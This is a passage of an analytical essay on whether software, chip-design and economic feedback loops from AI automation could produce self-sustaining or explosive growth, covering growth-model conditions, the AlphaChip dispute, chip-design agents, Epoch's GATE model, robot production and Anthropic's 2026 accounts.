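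Forethought puts the combined odds at 75 per cent. If the returns to software and chip technology were independent, the chance that at least one of these loops would suffice alone would already be 82.5 per cent, before counting the cases in which they suffice only together. The lower estimate therefore makes sense only if the returns tend to be high or low together, and Forethought gives two reasons why they might. Extra computing power may not make AI much more intelligent, which would weaken both chip loops. Or extra intelligence may not speed up research much, because experiments and other non-cognitive inputs limit it. That would weaken every loop, so someone who doubts the software loop on these grounds has no reason to be more hopeful about chips.

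### How two weak loops combine

Forethought combines loops by adding their returns. This rule comes from mathematical work that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues later set out in full in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They model research as a network of sectors, in which progress in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. They use "explosive" to mean super-exponential growth.

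Two sectors are enough to show how it works. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be their levels of technology and $g_1$ and $g_2$ their growth rates. Suppose each sector's research benefits from the other's technology, while its own ideas get harder to find:

$$g_1 = c_1\,A_2^{\,s_1} A_1^{-\beta_1} \qquad\qquad g_2 = c_2\,A_1^{\,s_2} A_2^{-\beta_2}$$

The exponents $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure the spillovers, the help each sector receives, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Growth in either sector would slow toward zero if the other stopped growing.

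For $g_1$ to hold steady, the help from sector 2 has to offset the harder ideas in sector 1, which requires $s_1 g_2 = \beta_1 g_1$. In the same way, $g_2$ holds steady if $s_2 g_1 = \beta_2 g_2$. Multiplying the two equations together cancels the growth rates and leaves $s_1 s_2 = \beta_1 \beta_2$. That is criticality for the pair. Growth accelerates if

$$s_1 s_2 > \beta_1 \beta_2$$

so the product of the spillovers has to exceed the product of the diminishing returns. Because the condition multiplies the spillovers, a strong link in one direction can make up for a weak link in the other. With both betas at 1, spillovers of 2 and 0.6 are enough, since their product is 1.2. But if either spillover is zero, no amount of help in the other direction will do. Brilliant chip-designing software doesn't close a loop if better chips do nothing for research on software.

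To apply this to AI, let $S$ be the efficiency of software and $H$ the computing power per chip. With a fixed number of chips, the amount of AI labour is proportional to $S \times H$. Suppose AI does a share $f_S$ of software research and a share $f_H$ of hardware research, and that 1 per cent more AI labour raises research effort in each field by that share of 1 per cent. Then, with $\lambda = 1$,

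$$g_S = c_S\,(SH)^{f_S} S^{-\beta_S} \qquad\qquad g_H = c_H\,(SH)^{f_H} H^{-\beta_H}$$

Software research receives a spillover of $f_S$ from chips. Its own diminishing returns fall from $\beta_S$ to $\beta_S - f_S$, because better software also supplies more AI labour. The same holds for hardware. The product condition becomes $f_S f_H > (\beta_S - f_S)(\beta_H - f_H)$, and multiplying out the brackets turns it into a sum:

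$$\frac{f_S}{\beta_S} + \frac{f_H}{\beta_H} > 1$$

Each term is one loop's research return multiplied by the share of the research that AI does. If one of the brackets is negative, that loop accelerates alone and its term is above 1. For example, if beta is 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware, and AI does half of software research and 12 per cent of hardware research, the terms are 0.5 and 0.6. Neither loop would accelerate alone, but the two accelerate together because their terms add up to 1.1, which is above 1.

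Laboratories also have to buy their chips, and this brings in the economic loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include it by letting higher output pay for more research. A simplified version of their condition assumes that the number of chips grows in step with output. Output rises when general research, meaning everything outside software and hardware, makes the economy more productive. It also rises when AI takes over part of ordinary production. With $f_G$ for AI's share of general research and $f_Y$ for its share of production, the same steps give

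$$\frac{f_S}{\beta_S} + \frac{f_H}{\beta_H} + \frac{f_G}{\beta_G} + f_Y > 1$$

In words, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns.

### How little automation it might take

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use a beta of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. The returns are the reciprocals of these values (1, 5 and about 0.32), so hardware accounts for most of the sum.

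Automating all software research and nothing else gives $1/1 = 1$, which is exactly the threshold. Automating 20 per cent of hardware research gives $0.2/0.2 = 1$, so a fifth of chip research counts for as much as all of software research. If AI does the same share of both, the threshold is at one part in six, or about 17 per cent. If it does the same share of the work in all sectors, the authors put the threshold at 13 per cent. (The simplified sum above gives just under 14.)

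These percentages are surprisingly low, and they depend on what a "share" means. In the equations, AI labour on a fifth of the tasks keeps raising total research effort, however far it outgrows human labour. A millionfold increase in AI labour would make hardware research 16 times as productive, even if people still did the other four fifths at their old speed. Anyone who thinks the human tasks would delay the rest will reject this assumption. However, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over more tasks fast enough.

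The simulation starts from trends in AI progress and assumes that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Under these assumptions, growth reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified sum, this case totals about 1.3. Automating all software research contributes 1, and automating only 5 per cent of hardware research contributes 0.25, which is most of the amount above 1.

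In such a run, much of the early acceleration would probably come from growth in computing power that is already under way, with feedback through chip research taking over later. In the equations, when software's beta is 1 and AI does all the software research, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas exactly offsets the extra labour that better software provides. Software progress then speeds up only as computing power grows, so chips that are twice as powerful double its pace. AI has little effect on chip research at first, because when it does 5 per cent of the work, a thousandfold increase in AI labour makes that research only 1.4 times as fast.

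The six-year figure is less reliable than the condition for accelerating growth, because it also depends on the starting growth rates. The simplified equations also treat each chip improvement as helping research immediately, and adding the time that factories need would push any date back.

### Where the hardware figure comes from

The hardware beta of 0.2 goes back to Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They examined Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. To measure research effort, they divided the total research spending of the main semiconductor firms by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number was 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971.

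These numbers show that chip progress has become much harder, which is what people usually cite them to prove, but they also imply a high return on research. Over those 43 years, research effort doubled about four times and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort. Effort grew by 6.8 per cent a year and transistor counts by 35 per cent, a ratio of about 0.2.

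The estimated return depends on which research is counted. In the 2017 draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, research effort grows by 4.8 per cent a year under the narrowest industry-wide count, which implies a return of about 7. Counting only Intel's research raises that growth to 13.6 per cent and lowers the return to about 2.6. The draft also assumes that transistor counts grew at a steady 35 per cent a year, and any recent slowdown would lower the return further. Forethought's starting figure of 5 uses computing power per dollar instead of transistor counts, so the high value is at least not limited to one measure of progress.

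Another problem with the 20 per cent threshold is that the spending figures cover equipment and materials as well as salaries, and AI can replace only the thinking. If human thought makes up 60 per cent of the inputs, as Forethought assumes, AI would have to do a third of the thinking to provide 20 per cent of the total inputs.

The next table gives the automation threshold for different hardware returns, with software's return at 1.

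| Return to hardware research | Hardware research alone | Equal shares of software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 17% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | out of reach | 67% |

Even in the last row, where the hardware return is 0.5, AI that did two thirds of the work in both fields would reach criticality, although chip research could never sustain acceleration alone. The view that chips and software suffice together can therefore hold with a hardware return much lower than 5, but a small amount of automation would no longer be enough.

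### Returns near the physical limits

All of this evidence comes from decades in which manufacturers could keep making transistors smaller. Chips can improve only so far, which a power law doesn't account for, so the return must eventually fall below 1. Forethought lowered the estimate from 6 to 4 by judging how far the return has already fallen, without measuring it close to a limit.

If research effort kept growing at its past rate of 6.8 per cent a year, the return would fall below 1 only if chips took more than about ten years to double in performance, compared with two years under Moore's law. A doubling time of four years would still imply a return of about 2.5. Moore's law could therefore end without bringing the chip-technology loop below the threshold. However, research effort may now be growing faster than it did before 2014, which would also lower the return.

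The return could also start high and fall quickly. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think the present kind of chip can improve roughly another hundredfold. If the return fell from 4 to zero over that range, in a straight line on a logarithmic scale of improvement, it would drop below 1 after about a thirtyfold improvement. The loop would accelerate strongly until then, but further acceleration would need a new kind of chip or help from another loop.

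### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

The best-known case of AI designing the chips that run AI is AlphaChip, which Google researchers described in the journal *Nature* in 2021. It performs macro placement, the step of chip design that decides where large blocks such as memory arrays go. The program puts the blocks on a grid one at a time. After placing them all, it receives a score based on wire length, density and congestion, and over many attempts it learns which choices score well. Its developers claimed that it took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts.

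*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the version of its TPU AI chip that it finished designing in 2020, 15 in the next version and 25 in the one after that. The paper also reports that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew each time. Because Google trains AI on TPUs, this is a small example of the chip-technology loop.

Outside researchers have had trouble confirming the lead. A team at the University of California, San Diego, reimplemented the method and found that it did not beat good conventional tools. Igor Markov, a chip-design specialist, reviewed that test and another in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) and accused the Google team of withholding critical steps of the method and most of the inputs needed to reproduce it. Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego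 team had not trained the program on other chips first, had used a twentieth as many machines to collect experience, stopped training too early and used outdated chip designs. They also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had co-written one of the studies he reviewed. *Nature* investigated and let Google's paper stand with an addendum.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, have since revised their work to meet most of these objections. They used the pre-trained version that Google released in 2024, with about ten times as many processes for collecting experience as before and twice the suggested number of training rounds, and tested it on designs for modern 7-nanometre chips. Human experts still did better with far fewer resources, as did simulated annealing, a decades-old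 method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it runs. Google's data and code were still not fully available in November 2025.

The dispute continues. Markov republished his analysis in November 2024 and added that "none of the major concerns about the Nature paper have been addressed", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. Google cites a blind internal comparison from 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties, but licence terms prevent Google from publishing such comparisons. Patrick Madden, an outside expert, asked in Communications of the ACM why Google does not run the public benchmarks. AlphaChip's layouts must be good enough to manufacture, because Google keeps using them in chips that are very important to its business.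 No one has publicly shown that they are better than what people or older programs would have produced, and the public tests suggest that they are not.

AlphaChip also has a weakness as a model for a feedback loop. It needs an enormous number of practice layouts, as *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) observes, and it can only do placement. The loop Forethought has in mind needs AI that can take over research in general.

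### Chip-design agents in 2026

Newer tools come closer to that. Their language models write the code that describes a chip's circuits, run simulations, read the results and try again. Cadence, one of the three companies that dominate chip-design software, announced in June 2026 that its agent had reached "Level 5" autonomy. Cadence says the agent makes checking a design more than 40 times as fast and cuts a typical five-week round of verification to less than a day (Express Computer, *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design, powered by NVIDIA*, 2026).

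In Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026), a Cadence director described the result more modestly as "bounded Level 5 in one domain". The same article points out that every published speed-up comes from the companies selling the tools or from their customers, often measured against different baselines. Conventional software checks everything the agents propose. Synopsys, the second of the three companies, insists that human engineers must always stay involved. Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026) reports that the company's new platform of seven specialised agents should become generally available by the end of 2026.

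Even if the figure of 40 were accurate, it would overstate the speedup for a whole project. If verification took half of a project's time and became 40 times as fast, the project would still take 51 per cent as long as before, and the other steps would limit any further gain.

Some claims concern whole chips rather than single design steps. In August 2026 a start-up called Architect Labs said that AI had developed almost all of one of its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports the claim but casts doubt on whether machines can design machines yet, since human engineers still choose the architecture and make the fundamental decisions. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), says that OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to get their Jalapeño chip ready for manufacturing, compared with the usual 18 to 24 months. It is unclear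 how much of the time saved was due to AI, because a simpler chip or a larger team could also shorten a project.

These tools also don't match the hardware return of 5, which describes transistor counts. Those counts rose mainly because manufacturers learned to make transistors smaller. Placement and verification tools help engineers make good use of an existing manufacturing process, and sooner, but they don't shrink transistors. The equation should use AI's share of all hardware research, including work on materials, lithography machines and factory processes. AI could do most of the work on circuit layouts and still fall well short of a fifth of all hardware research.

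Access to knowledge may decide how fast the share grows. The Huxiu article argues that data is the main barrier even in chip design, because most real designs never leave the companies that made them. This supports Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's reason for expecting chip research to follow software research. Several start-ups are trying to overcome this barrier by turning engineers' feedback into training exercises for AI, and OpenAI is developing specialised chip-design models with Synopsys. If such efforts work, the gap between automating software research and automating chip design could be shorter than Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expected in 2025, though manufacturing research would still need its own data and experiments.

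## The view that growth must run through the whole economy

AI laboratories buy chips with money from customers and investors, and chipmakers need factories, electricity and workers. On the view that growth must run through the whole economy, AI progress will accelerate only once AI does enough ordinary work for its earnings to pay for all of these. A laboratory that automated only its own research would soon have to wait for chips, and chip designers who automated only their design work would have to wait for factories.

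People who hold this view don't necessarily expect less change. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, former forecasters at Epoch AI, doubt there will be an intelligence explosion but expect an economy that doubles every year or two, according to the description of their podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They have since founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial stake in broad automation.

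### Ordinary work compared with research

Erdil and Matthew Barnett set out the economic argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, starting with how much research and development (R&D) has contributed to past growth. Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Private R&D accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that by official estimates, and public R&D for about the same, or about a fifth in total. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of know-how.

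Erdil and Barnett then compare the elasticities of output to labour and R&D. In the US economy, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, probably five times as much as 1 per cent more R&D would. Most of the revenue from AI that can do human work should therefore come from ordinary jobs, and the larger economy that results can reinvest in chips and everything else. Erdil and Barnett concede that the data may understate the effect of R&D, because much of its benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. But even if R&D accounted for all productivity growth not due to added equipment, they estimate that its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour.

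They also expect research jobs to be among the later ones that AI takes over completely. A US occupational survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judge that abstract reasoning is enough for only six of them, including just one of the five most important. By the time AI can do laboratory work, operate the equipment and work with colleagues, it should already have taken over many jobs that are more routine. They call the result a "general automation explosion", which the public would notice years before growth became explosive.

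The medical scientists are a weak example here, since AI research happens almost entirely on computers. Comparing economic value also doesn't settle which loop is strongest. Chip research is a tiny part of the economy, yet Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating a task there does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production. And a laboratory can run a powerful software loop even if its customers use far more AI than its researchers do. Erdil and Barnett's better argument is that software research needs experiments as well as ideas. If it does, the software loop stalls until someone supplies more chips, and a broadly automated economy could supply them fastest.

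### Epoch's GATE model

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's computer model of the economic loop, called Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. In the model, investment buys chips and pays for hardware and software research. Together these determine "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. Some of it goes into training, and more training lets AI do more kinds of task. The rest runs "digital workers", which do those tasks while people do the others. Their joint output pays for consumption and the next round of investment.

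An imaginary planner decides how much to invest to give a typical household the most valuable consumption over time. Expanding chip production quickly costs extra, and hardware efficiency has a ceiling.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, the world economy can grow by more than 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of all tasks. Growth above 30 per cent a year requires automating 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. Growth has recently averaged about 3 per cent a year.

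It is surprising that the other 70 per cent of tasks don't hold growth back more. GATE does include this kind of bottleneck, through a parameter $\rho$ (rho) that measures how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. If $x_i$ is the work done on task $i$, the standard formula for total effective labour is

$$L = \left(\int_0^1 x_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The default value of $\rho$ is $-0.65$. Because it is negative, $x_i^{\,\rho}$ shrinks to zero as AI's supply of a task grows without limit, leaving only the human tasks to determine $L$. If AI can do a share $f$ of the tasks, $L$ can rise at most by a factor of $(1-f)^{1/\rho}$, or $(1-f)^{1/\rho-1}$ if the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. The table gives these limits.

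| Tasks AI can do | Displaced workers stop working | Displaced workers move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.8 times |
| 70% | 6.4 times | 21 times |
| 90% | 35 times | 345 times |

At 30 per cent automation, effective labour can grow to at most two and a half times its original level. If capital grows as fast, that supports about five years of growth at 20 per cent a year, after which the economy slows unless AI has learned more tasks by then. The very fast growth in GATE depends on automation continuing to spread.

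In the model, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Actual capital spending on AI is only now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The model's figure is so high because wages worldwide total roughly $50 trillion a year, which makes automating work even a little sooner worth an enormous investment.

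Potlogea and Ho tried to make these results less extreme by assuming that companies miss out on part of the benefit of their research, that investors are unsure how much AI could ever automate, and that displaced workers never find other tasks. The first two changes cut initial investment only from 24 to 15 per cent of world output. With all three, growth was still 12 per cent a year at 40 per cent automation and became explosive around full automation.

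GATE's developers don't believe the model's dates. Its default run has the world economy growing by 23 per cent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely, and they aren't certain why real investment is so much lower than the investment the model's planner chooses. GATE leaves out shortages of data, the time firms take to adopt new technology, and market power, all of which would slow growth. It also assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, although Epoch AI acknowledges in its announcement of *GATE* (2025) that much of the work would need robots. Progress in technologies other than AI would speed growth up, but the model leaves that out too.

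GATE doesn't settle whether the economic view or the software view is right either. In the model, software efficiency can multiply many times over in a year only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, above 1,000 per cent a year. Potlogea and Ho therefore say that a software explosion as people usually describe it isn't possible in GATE, but that result follows from how the model is built. GATE does show that an ordinary growth model, with bottlenecks between tasks, produces very fast growth once AI labour can pay for more AI labour.

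### Three channels in one condition

A weaker version of the economic view holds that the software loop matters but needs help from money. Cunningham and colleagues have a condition for this case. Write $\beta$, as before, for how fast ideas get harder to find, and use single letters for the other elasticities:

- $q$: software progress with respect to AI capability
- $a$: capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency
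- $y$: output with respect to capability
- $t$ and $d$: capability with respect to training compute and to data
- $e$ and $n$: software progress with respect to experimental compute and to the computing power that runs AI researchers

Progress accelerates without outside help if

$$\frac{q\,a}{\beta} \;+\; y\,(t+d) \;+\; \frac{a\,y\,(e+n)}{\beta} \;>\; 1$$

The term $qa/\beta$ is the core software loop. The term $y(t+d)$ is an indirect economic loop, in which more capable AI raises output, the output pays for more training compute and data, and these make AI more capable again. This loop doesn't require better algorithms, so in principle it could drive the acceleration by itself. The last term is a direct economic loop, in which the extra output pays for computing power that researchers use to improve algorithms.

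Suppose, with invented numbers, that the core loop has a strength of 0.6, the indirect loop 0.2 and the direct loop 0.3. Each is well below 1, but they sum to 1.1, so progress accelerates. The elasticity $y$ appears in both economic terms, the indirect and direct loops. If $y$ were halved, so that each gain in capability raised output by half as large a percentage, their combined strength would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The overall sum would then be 0.85, below the threshold, even though the software had not changed.

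The condition generously assumes that computing power and data accumulate in proportion to output. If output doubles, so does the rate at which the economy adds chips. This is plausible as long as suppliers can expand. But if an essential part, such as memory chips, is in short supply, doubling the budget mostly raises its price.

Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated the sum. Estimating it requires five elasticities beyond those used for the software loop alone, and they find little direct evidence for $y$ at the level of a whole country. They focus their calculations on the core loop, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. In the invented example, therefore, the total of 1.1 means that progress will eventually accelerate, but the pace depends on how long it takes to turn revenue into working data centres.

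### One company's revenue and a nation's output

The elasticity $y$ is likely to be much larger for a single AI company's revenue than for national output. A company with a better model can take customers from its rivals, buy many more chips without noticeably raising their price, and borrow against future sales. A country can't do these things on the same scale. One company's gain may be another's loss, and if every company orders more chips at once, they bid against each other.

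The company loop can still run for a long time before it needs the national one. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If that revenue tripled every year, roughly the recent pace for AI companies, it would reach the world's wage bill of $50 trillion after about six years. AI would have to raise output substantially long before then, because customers could not otherwise afford it. Cunningham and colleagues mention that productivity growth might not keep up with the cost of AI research, so that laboratories "run out of GDP".

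Total spending reaches the same limit sooner. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year. If spending had to grow as fast, $1 trillion a year would become $100 trillion, about all of current world output, in under four years. If the cost of computing power halved every year, spending would take a little over nine years to reach that level.

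### The industrial explosion

For national output to grow fast enough, AI has to do physical work as well. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes what might follow in three stages, which two of its researchers, Davidson and MacAskill, also discuss in a podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?* At first, AI directs human workers. Forethought thinks this could raise physical output about tenfold over some years. Output would roughly double as workers become more productive, double again as people move from office jobs to physical ones, and triple through better organisation. The number of available workers limits these gains. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and factories run by AI build copies of themselves, about once a year with present technology. In the last stage, machines assemble products atom by atom.

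Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for a physical economy that eventually doubles every week. Forethought uses Wright's law to explain how doubling times could fall from years to much shorter periods. Wright's law is the observation that each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the cost of a unit by a roughly constant percentage. If, to use an invented figure, each doubling of the robot population took 20 per cent less time than the last, a doubling time that started at one year would fall below a week after 18 doublings. These would take just under five years and leave about 260,000 times as many robots. More intelligent AI would give this process a one-time boost. If the AI learned ten times as much from each robot, the industry would reach any given doubling time with a tenth as many robots, and then improve at the same rate as before.

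It is doubtful that the law would hold at such speeds. Concrete takes time to set and parts take time to ship, and these delays would make up a larger share of each doubling time as the other steps got faster. More robots would also need proportionally more raw materials.

The figure of one year for present technology has some independent support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates it from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. A method due to von Neumann finds the fastest rate at which all of them could expand together. For a single industry that makes everything it needs, the calculation reduces to

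$$g = \frac{1-m}{k}$$

where $m$ is the share of output that goes on materials and wear, and $k$ is the value of the buildings, machines and robots needed to produce one unit of output a year. If $m$ were 0.3 and $k$ were 1 (again invented), $g$ would be 0.7 and the industry would double in about a year. Human labour doesn't appear in the formula because robots are part of $k$. In today's economy, by contrast, extra factories would stand empty for lack of workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce.

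Binder finds that robots and computer chips make up so little of total output that making them ten times as expensive would hardly change the result. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Growth would be slower at first because few autonomous robots exist yet, with overall production taking several years to double and electricity generation about four.

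He also replies to the objection that some tasks will always need people. If one task in 20 does, the workers freed from the other 19 can do it, and production can grow 20-fold before workers run short. The reply is weaker if the remaining task takes years to learn. Cheap oil would run out, but an economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would still double in about two years. This growth begins only when AI can do any work that people can, and Binder says current systems are not close to that.

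Recent robot production gives an idea of the starting point. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Annual output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of industrial robotic arms, a mature business with 570,000 units a year, was doubling only every eight years.

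Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China at best and usually more than two years in the West. The scarcest component is the precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. The present supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought all of it. Denain and Rivière think 5 to 10 million a year is plausible by the end of 2030 and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years. The estimates differ partly because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion and mostly leave out robots that build robots, the feedback that drives Binder's result. Billions of people do physical work, so even if Binder is right, the robot workforce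 would be small by comparison for some years.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

The company loop is much easier to observe. In late October 2026, Anthropic published its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, while its spending on computing power and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. A year earlier, the company had spent $2 on computing for every dollar it took in. Now it spent about 55 cents. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. (The reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year is mainly an accounting effect of the rise in Anthropic's own value.)

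In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described a structural problem for AI laboratories: every new customer adds to their computing bills. Anthropic's bill grew, but its revenue grew several times as fast, leaving more of each dollar of sales for research and more chips, as the economic loop requires.

The accounts don't show how strong the loop is, because revenue can rise for reasons other than better AI, such as having enough chips to serve customers who were already waiting. Competition also makes the loop's strength harder to measure. Growth slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. If sales depend on being ahead of rivals, part of one company's elasticity disappears when all the laboratories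 improve together.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop of AI improving AI, and that the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. On this reading, the economic loop exists largely to support the software loop, and the two views describe parts of the same company.

### Growth on investors' money

Cunningham and colleagues observe that AI laboratories' budgets come mostly from investors who expect large profits later, rather than from current revenue. Anthropic is a partial exception. By Mowshowitz's count, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so its operations have used little of the money.

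Anthropic's commitments for the future are far larger. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, cites $441 billion of commitments, and Mowshowitz puts those for computing power alone at roughly $800 billion. At the third quarter's rate, these sums equal six and a half to twelve years of revenue. Anthropic can meet its commitments only if sales keep growing very fast or investors provide much more money.

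Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's case to conclude in August that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's share sale could raise as much as $100 billion. But investors had become more nervous by October. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that technology shares fell worldwide over debt-financed spending on AI, and some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

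Investors' expectations make the loop faster, since a laboratory can order chips years before the AI that runs on them earns anything. They also make it fragile, because investors can change their minds about the same AI in a week, whereas in the model the money available for chips rises or falls only with AI's capability. The money also moves among a fairly small group of companies. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it computing power and resell its models. A loss of confidence could therefore affect Anthropic's investors, suppliers and sales channels at the same time.

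### Power and local opposition

Data centres also need electricity as well as money. If electricity generation takes four years to double even in Binder's automated economy, computing power can't keep doubling every seven months for long unless chips do far more with each kilowatt-hour or data centres take electricity from other users. Growth in the number of chips would eventually slow to the pace at which the country builds power stations, however much customers were willing to pay.

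Local opposition has so far been a smaller obstacle. Citing The Economist, Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That three-year total is less than a tenth of what the AI industry now invests worldwide each year. Opposition could become more serious if it spreads to the few places with spare power, because a laboratory that loses such a site may have the chips and the money but no site with enough power to run the chips.

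## The view that AI speeds research without self-sustaining acceleration

AI may make research several times faster without any feedback loop, or combination of loops, reaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of the AI tools that researchers now use. Some observers see the early stages of the feedback loop that Good described, while others see people doing their usual work with better tools.

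A loop below the threshold still adds to progress as long as outside inputs keep growing. Suppose that more staff and more chips would by themselves make algorithmic efficiency grow at a steady rate $g_0$. Better algorithms then make AI more useful in research, which adds a little growth, which adds a little more. If $s$ is the strength of the core software loop, on a scale where 1 is the threshold, the research equation gives a total growth rate of

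$$g = \frac{g_0}{1-s}$$

At $s = 0.5$ the feedback doubles the pace of progress, and at $s = 0.9$ it multiplies the pace by ten. Even at $s = 0.9$, progress would slow if the numbers of staff and chips stopped growing.

A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the loop at about three fifths of the strength required for self-sustaining acceleration, which would make progress 2.5 times as fast as without feedback. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the scale used here, that puts $s$ between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback adds only 11 to 25 per cent to the pace.

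One reply to Naam is that the strength of the loop can change. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Even a large shortfall applies only to the models measured, so anyone who argues that the loop will stay below the threshold needs to explain why better AI would not close the gap.

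### When the slowest task sets the pace

AI may speed research without causing self-sustaining acceleration because of what economists call weak links. Research consists of many tasks, and doing more of one rarely makes up for doing too little of another.

Take a project that lasts 100 days, and suppose AI can do 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times as fast as before. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 5. In general, if AI does a share $f$ of the work $k$ times as fast,

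$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

| Share of the work AI does | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI does 80 per cent of the work, making it infinitely fast helps less than raising its share to 95 per cent at the old speed. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI can speed up a field: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. The formula includes the first two and sets the bottlenecks at their most severe, because it allows no substitution between tasks.

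He had already worked on this problem with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, the economist behind the research equation. Their *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* treats automation as spreading through many tasks, in producing both goods and ideas. When the tasks can't easily replace one another, growth depends on the ones that are essential and hard to improve, however good machines become at the rest. But Cunningham and colleagues also credit the paper with deriving the conditions under which automation could make growth explosive.

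Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, supports the argument with history. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Computers' share of the value added by American businesses has been only about 3 to 4.5 per cent since 1985, because falling prices have offset their spread. Jones also gives the example of radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that the world should stop training them, but there are now more of them, on higher pay, because reading scans is only part of the job.

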